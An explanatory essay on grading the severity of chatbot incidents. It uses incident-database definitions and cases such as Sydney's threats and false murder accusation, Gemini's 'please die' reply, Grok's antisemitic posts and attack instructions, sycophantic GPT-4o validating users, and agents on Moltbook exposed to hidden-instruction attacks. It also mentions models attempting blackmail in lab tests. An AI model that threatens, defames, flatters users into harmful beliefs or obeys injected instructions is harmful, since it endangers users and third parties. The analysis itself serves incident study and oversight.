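# How to grade the severity of chatbot misbehavior reported in public

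## What is being graded when a chatbot misbehaves in public?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since 2023, people have published many examples of chatbots insulting users, threatening them, pleading with them, and giving them dangerous advice. The evidence is often a screenshot. Journalists decide whether to write about an incident, the company decides what to fix and what to say, the editors of incident databases decide whether to list it, and in some places a regulator has to decide whether the law applies.

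People who judge a chatbot's misbehavior often disagree about how serious it was, partly because they mean different things by "serious". The alarm an output causes doesn't always match the risk it poses, so it is useful for readers of such reports to compare the two. For example, a threat can frighten many readers even if the chatbot can't act on it, while a calm paragraph that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may frighten nobody, even though following it could hurt someone.

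### One reply, from screenshot to database

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*, the first twenty or so exchanges were ordinary. Then Reddy asked about children raised by their grandparents, and Gemini answered with a paragraph that addressed him as "you, human", called him "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please."

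Reddy and his sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, were the first to judge the reply. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, he said it scared him for more than a day, and she said she had not felt such panic in a long time. She posted the chat log on Reddit, where it went viral, according to TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* Crowds judge mostly by sharing, but some users there and on other forums suggested that someone had triggered the reply on purpose or altered it. Reddy said he had done nothing to incite it, and Google did not answer CBS's questions on that point.

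Reporters judged the one-paragraph message through word choice and through comparisons with harms of very different severity. CBS called it "threatening" in a headline. The article also mentioned a lawsuit in which a mother claims that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged her 14-year-old son to take his life, and Google search answers that had recommended eating a small rock every day. PC Gamer expressed relief that Gemini had no access to "the nuclear button".

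Google told CBS that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. In a statement on X, which Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reproduces, the company wrote that this looked like "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that it was working to disable further sharing of the chat. "Non-sensical" describes what lay behind the words, and "isolated" describes how often they occur, though Google gave no figure. Neither description addresses the siblings' concern that a person alone and considering self-harm could have read the same message and gone "over the edge".

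The case was last entered in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI failures whose human editors work mainly from news reports. The entry, *Incident 845*, has a cautious title, which says that Gemini "allegedly" generated a threatening response. It links to the conversation, attaches two news articles, and names both Reddy and Gemini users in general as the harmed parties. Software then filed it under "exposure to toxic content". These labels classify the episode by kind, but none of them records how bad it was. An entry is also not a finding of fact, because the database records public allegations and does not adjudicate every claim in them (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

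The other large list is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models read news coverage and label each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models also label the individual articles, and if those labels differ, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. A label can depend heavily on a reporter's phrasing, as in an earlier controversy over alleged political bias in Gemini's answers. The monitor's record of that event, *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation* (2024), shows that the model classified one article as describing realized harm and another as documenting no harm.

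### Incident, hazard and near miss

The monitor's labels come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper written for the OECD after a review of more than thirty frameworks and legal texts. An AI incident, in their wording, is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be:

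- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Its definition lists the same harms as the definition of an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, meaning events that could have led to an incident, as hazards.

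The AIID's editors instead define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played an important part, so near misses count as incidents. They use a separate category, issues, for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Atherton and McGregor also require that something outside the system prevented the damage in a near-harm event, a condition the OECD wording lacks. A safeguard that worked as designed usually does not count. Their guide illustrates this with examples involving a robot, which the two sets of definitions classify roughly as follows.

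| What happened | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car hits someone | Incident | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| The robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not near harm |
| Researchers describe a weakness that nobody has exploited | Hazard | Issue |

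The other difference is the word "alleged", which lets an editor log a case based on a credible report before anyone has established the harm.

The terminology is still unsettled. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to align their "issues" with it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still found the field split over whether the definition should require realized harm. They add that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

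Narrow definitions are simplest. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm and exposed a fault that could cause it elsewhere. Under these definitions, totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID) need a note saying that they include near harm.

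The Gemini reply is hard to classify. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an offensive response is "not automatically an incident", and that they should look for something more, such as psychological injury or a credible chain of events that nearly ended in harm. Reddy was afraid for a day, which might qualify if that counts as psychological injury. His sister, Sumedha Reddy, came close to describing a near miss when she said he luckily had her support in that moment, but nothing in the coverage suggests that he was in danger of hurting himself. The reply is a hazard because another reader might have been in danger.

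Even if people agreed on what to call an incident, they would still have to grade its severity. Perset and Aranda define a "serious" incident as one involving death, serious harm to health or comparable damage, but they leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

### Sampling, roles and tools

Three facts about these systems change how a screenshot should be read.

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. This process, called sampling, can produce different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a chatbot gives a vicious answer once in a million messages. A tester who tries fifty prompts will almost certainly not see one, but if users send ten million messages a day, they will get about ten vicious answers a day. Paeth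 and colleagues similarly note that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small rate of false statements reaches thousands of people. A screenshot can therefore be genuine even if testers can't reproduce the reply, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such replies.

The earlier conversation also shapes each reply. After the Gemini story spread, PPC Land reported on screenshots in which a user had answered "But I don't want to" and received further drafts urging death. The screenshots are decent evidence that the exchange was real, but they are little help in judging how readily Gemini produces abuse in a new conversation, because the model was continuing text that already contained it.

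Users can also give a chatbot a role. If a user asks it to play a gangster, it will write a gangster's threats, and the request is easy to crop out of a screenshot. Companies assign roles through a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer adds to every conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025. The new instruction called for a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. People who saw only the replies could not have known that an instruction had prompted them.

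A plain chatbot only produces text, so any further harm depends on what the reader does with it. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. The same model can run in both kinds of product, so readers can't tell from the word "chatbot" in a headline what the system could do.

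### Three meanings of "severe"

Suppose a chatbot with no tools is helping someone with a refund letter and suddenly writes "I will ruin you." The user posts a screenshot, and ten million people see it. How severe is this?

If severity means realized harm, the damage the episode has already caused, the answer is probably "not very". One person had an unpleasant evening.

Severity can also mean present risk, which is the harm the same behavior could cause now, weighted by how likely that harm is. Perset and Aranda describe risk this way, as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. This chatbot has no email account, no access to money and no way to reach the user once the window is closed, so the remaining risk is the effect of its words on readers, multiplied by how often it produces them. That risk is probably small, but nobody can be sure without knowing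 the rate.

Severity can also mean warning value, or what the episode shows about how later or more capable systems may behave. In this sense, the same reply might be graded high or low depending on the context. If the model became hostile with no prompting, and the company plans to give it control of users' email next year, the reply deserves a proper investigation. If the user had asked the model to play a gangster, the reply has almost no warning value.

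The argument over Gemini looks different once present risk and warning value are separated. Google played down the warning value by calling the reply "non-sensical" and the present risk by calling it "isolated". The Reddy siblings were also talking about present risk, but for one vulnerable reader rather than the average user. PC Gamer's joke about the nuclear button was about warning value. Google could be right that the reply was a rare glitch even if the Reddys are right that it might have killed someone.

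Credibility is the strength of the evidence that the behavior happened and that nobody staged, prompted or misread it. Graders should record it separately from severity, because averaging the two would make a horrifying report with weak evidence look like a moderate problem, when someone should check it quickly. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to avoid, where possible, screenshots "with no recoverable provenance". The Gemini case did well by that standard because the conversation itself was online.

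Salience is how strongly an output draws attention, whether because it is threatening, emotional or just strange. "I will ruin you" is highly salient. Salience also helps determine which episodes are available to grade. The AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), observed that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean serious damage. The page for Incident 845 lists three older cases with similar text, and their report counts are close: 27 for a security robot that rolled over a child in a mall, 29 for a security robot that ended up in a fountain, and 28 for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which allegedly posted racist and anti-Semitic messages on Twitter. Three entries are weak evidence, and the counts also depend on what people submit (the Gemini case went viral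 but has only two reports). But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in general: databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. It adds that raw counts mix up how willing people are to report, how widely a system is used, and how often it does harm per use.

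Alarm still has some value as a signal. A frightening message can harm the person it addresses, and in the Gemini case public alarm came before Google's promise to investigate. If alarm tracks risk, the most alarming episodes should also tend to be those in which the system could do real damage, the behavior kept recurring, or the words gave someone a workable way to cause harm.

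## How dangerous were the chatbots that threatened people or sounded distressed?

Nobody has documented a physical injury from any of the five episodes below, which were among the most widely shared chatbot scares of 2023 to 2026. But they differ a lot in how close they came to causing harm. One chatbot made threats it had no way to carry out. Another posted on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. In the most recent case, the alarming posts drew attention away from a security flaw that could have let strangers take over other people's agents.

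### Sydney, February 2023

Microsoft launched a chat feature for its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, at first only for people on a waitlist. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within days, testers were posting conversations in which the chatbot was hostile and called itself Sydney, a code name from its development.

The best-known account is *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, by the New York Times columnist Roose (2023). Over two hours, the chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive, listed hacking and spreading misinformation among its dark wishes, declared that it loved him, and then insisted that he was unhappily married. The chatbot also threatened other testers. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* quotes a message that the chatbot sent to the philosopher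 Seth Lazar and deleted moments later, which included "I can blackmail you" and "I can ruin you". O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* describes a long exchange with the Associated Press in which the chatbot compared a reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder.

Users had prompted this behavior to varying degrees. Roose had introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. Its answer opened with a reminder that this was "just an experiment". He hadn't asked for declarations of love, but the chatbot kept making them after he changed the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to talking about love. The Associated Press had asked about the chatbot's past mistakes. Marvin von Hagen,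 a German student, had published what appeared to be the chatbot's confidential rules, and five days later he asked what it knew about him. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

Sydney could only search the web and write text. Roose told readers that it could talk about destructive acts but not carry them out. Users were still asking Microsoft to add features such as sending email. Search did make the threats more personal, because the chatbot correctly listed von Hagen's public details before calling him a threat. He told TIME that he didn't feel at risk because its abilities were so limited.

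The behavior recurred across many users, but Microsoft never published a rate, and the screenshots that reached the press were the most dramatic ones. The behavior may also have begun before the launch. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. When Gupta threatened to report a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, it allegedly answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat feature, which it began testing in India in late 2020.

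A week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* blamed the chatbot's behavior on conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and on the model's tendency to mirror the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't run into it. O'Brien's report contradicts part of Microsoft's explanation, because the chatbot became defensive after only a handful of questions.

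Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. Its follow-up post under the same title reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If that counts both sides, those conversations held at least 25 questions each, so at least one conversation in a hundred was long enough to fall in the range Microsoft considered troublesome. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and let users choose a tone. Bing also began to decline questions about Sydney or its feelings. These changes made the behavior rarer without showing what had caused it.

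The documented harm is small. Roose had trouble sleeping, and other testers were shaken. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected when Microsoft described the problem as one of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. The murder accusation, for example, required no hacking, but it could have damaged someone's reputation if a reader had believed it.

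### Gemini's "please die", November 2024

The published conversation shows much less provocation than Roose's did: Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die after a series of homework questions.

Gemini had no means of hurting him itself, but a message urging death could push the few readers who are in a crisis toward suicide. Most readers would be upset or amused. The present risk depends on how often Gemini produces these replies and how many of the people who get them are vulnerable. If one user in a thousand were in such a crisis, a thousand replies like this one would reach about one of them. Google did not publish how often the replies occurred or how many users were vulnerable, and may not have known.

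It is also unclear whether the behavior recurred, since the further drafts urging death all came from the same conversation. Google said it had acted to prevent similar replies but did not say what it had changed. The only documented harm is the fear that Reddy and his sister described.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the Gemini reply. That isn't strong evidence that Google foresaw this general kind of failure, because nearly half of the study's valid matches between incidents and disclosures rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

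### Gemini's loops of self-abuse, August 2025

In the summer of 2025, people who used Gemini for programming began posting screenshots of it berating itself. In one from June, it called the code cursed and itself a fool, and said it was quitting. The most famous screenshot spread in August. After failing to fix a bug, Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and the universe, then repeated "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times.

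The users had asked only for working code. The model had failed several times in a row, so the conversation was already full of errors and apologies. Each repetition of a phrase can also make the next one more probable, which is enough to explain why the model kept repeating itself. It doesn't explain why the repeated phrases expressed self-hatred, though frustrated programmers do write this way online.

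Many readers were worried for Gemini this time. The screenshots are poor evidence that it was suffering, because a model trained on human writing can write despairing text whether or not it feels anything. The more ordinary risk was that a model writing that it should give up might also delete work, since Gemini was often running inside programming software that let it edit files. In the widely shared examples, users mostly just lost time.

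The behavior recurred within conversations and across users. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" and joked that Gemini was not having that bad of a day. The company told reporters that it had already shipped updates that reduced the problem and was working on a full fix. It also said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic, though for a product this popular that could still mean a great many conversations.

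### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag its account on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. It also gave users instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota, and assaulting him.

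Some of these users were plainly trying to get offensive answers, but xAI had made that easy. Days earlier, it had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In an apology on July 12, the company mainly blamed an update to the code around the model. The update had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Its replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too. Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Sydney, though Sydney was mirroring people in private conversations.

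Grok's important capability was publishing replies on X, where anyone could read them, without a person checking them first. Its words could reach an audience without anyone sharing a screenshot, and a post could target someone who had never used the chatbot. The instructions about Stancil, unlike Sydney's threats, were also something a hostile reader could have tried to follow.

The faulty code was live for about 16 hours. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok's text replies, removed the instruction about political incorrectness, and later removed the old code. It said the underlying language model was not the cause. That may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because a changed instruction had also caused the May 2025 episode in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". In November 2025, French prosecutors widened an investigation of X after Grok posted Holocaust denial in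 French.

The actual harm was larger than in the earlier cases. Grok published hate speech and a plan to attack a named man, Stancil, and a Turkish court ordered some of its content blocked after it insulted the country's president. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked Stancil because of the posts.

### Moltbook, early 2026

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents would post and humans would only watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, email and other accounts. Posts soon appeared announcing a new religion, proposing a private language for agents and, in one widely shared manifesto, calling for the end of humanity.

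Nobody knows exactly how many of these posts people wrote or steered. An owner could tell an agent what to post, and a person could post directly while posing as an agent, because the site had no reliable way to tell the difference. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced posts from those agents made on their own. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so an account that posts irregularly has probably had human help. Li traced six viral phenomena on the site and found that none had clearly begun with an agent acting on its own. Three began with accounts whose timing pointed to human involvement, one was mixed, and two had too little history to classify. Irregular timing removes most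 of the reason to read the manifesto as a sign of what agents want, though it can't prove that a human wrote a given sentence.

Many of the agents could run commands on their owners' computers, and they read one another's posts. An agent could therefore cause harm without any hatred of humanity. Someone could hide an instruction in a post, and an agent that read it might obey, for example by sending out its owner's private data.

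The site's security made this worse. Wiz found that anyone who looked up a key in the website's code could open Moltbook's database. The database exposed about 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. A stranger could have used the tokens to take over any agent's account on the site. For a time, outsiders could also change posts, so they could have put hidden instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz, and there's no public evidence of a large attack that used the exposed data.

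*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied criteria for international escalation to ten incidents, including a fault of this kind, an exposed database on a platform for agents. On a severity scale that runs up to 5, it rated the realized harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the database. The paper classed the case as an "alert", one step below full escalation, because it was a near miss that had revealed a wider weakness.

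### Where the five cases differ

The table gives each case a rough grade for each of the three meanings of severity. "Present risk" means the risk at the time, before any fix.

| Case | Realized harm | Present risk | Warning value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Distress and false accusations, mostly among testers | Low: search but no other tools | Disputed |
| Gemini, "please die" | One or two frightened people | Low for most readers, grave for a few; rate unknown | Moderate: nothing in the chat explains the reply |
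| Gemini's loops | Mostly lost time | Low, but higher if the model could delete files | Modest |
| Grok | Published hate speech, a plan to attack a named man | High for about 16 hours | High: old instructions were enough to cause it |
| Moltbook | Exposed messages, addresses and login tokens | High until the fix, because of the database | High for agent security, low for hostility to humans |

How frightening an incident sounds does not closely match its grade. Sydney's threats and Moltbook's manifesto were about as frightening as chatbot text gets, but neither gave anyone a practical way to do harm. The open database did, though it was much less frightening to read about. Grok is the case where the offensive words were also the danger, because publishing them was itself the harm.

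A chatbot's access to tools can greatly change how severe a statement is. Sydney's "I can blackmail you" was an empty threat in 2023. Since then, models have attempted blackmail in laboratory tests that gave them a simulated email account, and in February 2026 an agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

### What did Sydney show?

Within days, researchers began to argue about how serious a warning Sydney was. *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected eleven examples of hostile conversations. Evan Hubinger works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. He argued that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably didn't want a search engine that threatened its users, but had released one anyway. He did not argue that Sydney could hurt anyone. ChatGPT also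 made things up, but it was very hard to get it to threaten anybody.

Hubinger also suggested a "scary hypothesis" that Bing might be running on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that this sort of behavior might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, the problem would get worse as models improved.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the examples were a poor choice, because a model can write about ways to kill someone without computing anything about killing, just as it can make up a citation without referring to any real source. Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, similarly guessed that the chatbot was imitating a kind of story from its training data. That data contains plenty of fiction about machines that want to escape, and Roose's questions about dark wishes encouraged similar output. 80,000 Hours wrote in *What Bing’s chatbot can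 tell us about AI risk* that the most worrying systems would have goals and make plans to reach them, and that Bing probably did neither.

This reply is convincing about Sydney's intentions. Nobody produced evidence of a plan behind the threats, and a model that recommends rakes between declarations of love doesn't look like it is pursuing a goal. The reply is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the behavior, because a model that is only playing a role can still do real damage if it has tools. One commenter asked what would happen if a future model with unrestricted internet access wrote that it was thinking about ways to kill someone. It might continue the text, in which it was already the villain, by writing a request to another computer. Another commenter pointed to robots whose movements follow plans written by a language model, where a violent sentence in the plan could become a violent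 act.

Microsoft's explanation about long conversations has weaker support. It fits Roose's two-hour conversation well, but not the Associated Press's exchange, which involved only a handful of questions. One commenter on Hubinger's post also reported a defensive reply to a harmless question about pictures made from text characters. Another granted that many users had been prodding the chatbot, but argued that ChatGPT would not have responded similarly to the same prompts. That comparison means the prompts can't be the whole cause. Something about this model, or how Microsoft had trained and instructed it, made hostility easy to trigger.

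The writer Gwern Branwen proposed an answer in the comments. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped this step and instead trained an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on sample dialogues. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, and Gwern regards the rest as confirmed too. When OpenAI put its own version of GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March 2023, no comparable wave of threats followed. More training seems to have removed most of the hostility, which counts against the scary hypothesis, at least for models of that generation.

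Sydney turned out to be weaker evidence about what models will do than Hubinger feared, but it has held up better as evidence about companies. Microsoft's *The new Bing*, an April 2023 account of its safety work, describes months of tests before the launch, in which experts deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers and software simulated conversations and scored them. Microsoft nevertheless wrote that it had learned about the trouble with long conversations during the public preview. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, called the behavior "a genuine surprise" and wrote that a year of tests in several countries had brought no complaints of this type.

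If Gupta's forum post is genuine, it is hard to reconcile with that last claim. Gwern also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Either Microsoft did not predict how its product would behave, or some people there had been warned and the company launched it anyway. The public evidence doesn't show which, but both are reasons to question the decision to release it.

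Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot", and thought people should expect the same carelessness with a more dangerous system. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that the phrase is circular, because an event counts as a warning only for people it convinces, and everyone else sees a minor bug that somebody fixed. 80,000 Hours compared Sydney's launch to that of a buggy video game and guessed that companies would take more care as the stakes rose. xAI's handling of Grok is some evidence against that guess. More than two years after Sydney, xAI changed the instructions of a chatbot that could post publicly on X, and noticed the result only after the posts were up.

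## Which serious failures came without alarming words?

A chatbot can also do damage while it flatters someone, carries out an ordinary request or works through a technical problem. Users have little reason to take a screenshot of such a conversation until something goes wrong outside it. Hardly any of the cases below began with alarming words. They include deaths that families blame on ChatGPT, large numbers of sexual images of real people and a break-in at another company.

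### The flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. In one widely shared screenshot, it congratulated a person who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

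The cause was in the reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and several others together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it separately.

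The combined update generally did well in automated tests of its behavior, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model by hand and reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the test results and user feedback, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

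The user trial was bound to miss this failure because people enjoy flattery. Users will give a chatbot that threatens them a thumbs-down, and a company that watches the ratings will notice, but they will rate a flattering chatbot highly, so it will look better than the one it replaced.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem. OpenAI didn't publish how many of them received bad advice or acted on it, so the realized harm is unknown. The warning value is high because the checks that failed were the ones OpenAI relied on for every update.

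### Long, agreeable conversations

Withdrawing the update did not end the problem, since milder agreement can also do harm if it lasts long enough. The best published numbers come from the companies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated, agitated state). It separately estimated that 0.15% have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, and the two groups overlap. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly included suicidal ideation in the 0.07%.

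Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people in any population that large would be in crisis without a chatbot, and OpenAI published no comparison with people who don't use one. False alarms can also distort the estimates because the signs are rare. Suppose 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds both but wrongly flags another 5. It would report 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and most of those flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

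ChatGPT's replies to these people matter more for grading its behavior. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations and counted how often the replies met its own standards. The previous version of GPT-5 met them 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. On a similar set about suicide and self-harm, the scores were 77% and 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly, so 27% is not how often GPT-5 answered well in ordinary use, but it is still a poor score for a model that the public was already using. The standard is also a little subjective, because the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

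Anthropic has published a study of what its own chatbot, Claude, does in such conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential, which includes the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. They rated that potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI was counting users and their symptoms. At the rate Anthropic found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

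Usually the user brought a suspicion or a hope, Claude confirmed it, and the user came back with a more extreme version. Claude rarely introduced the false belief itself. In one group of conversations, people who thought they were under surveillance described ordinary events such as technical glitches, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude told other users that they really were prophets. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, the highest share of any subject, compared with less than 1% for software development.

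Sharma and colleagues also found signs in 0.048% of all conversations that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted. Some of these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had little reason to complain. Conversations rated moderate or severe received more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, the same pattern that misled OpenAI in April.

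More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe", so the study's rate of severe cases could be off by a good deal. The 0.048% may be too low, because the chat doesn't show when someone acts on a false belief and never returns to it. Disempowerment potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations users submitted as feedback, and the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed.

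A standing harm has no single event to report. It continues over time, is mild in most individual cases, and is spread over many people. Checking replies one at a time won't find it either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and argues that a whole relationship can end badly without any single message crossing a safety threshold.

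### What the lawsuits allege

Most of what the public knows about individual cases comes from lawsuits, which describe chat logs in detail but give only one side's account until a court tests it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning and carrying out his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were and did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both claims could be true and ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, because a chatbot can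 recommend a crisis line and then make things worse in its next reply. More than 100 referrals would also mean that the subject kept coming up. The April update played no part, because Raine died about two weeks before it.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or into delusions, including some with no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut, brought what Fortune (2025) called the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities.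 This is their main complaint, and it has little to do with anything ChatGPT wrote.

The state cases have moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a San Francisco judge had agreed to coordinate 12 of them and had paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge. A federal suit over the Connecticut deaths is further along. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it. The ruling did not decide what caused the deaths.

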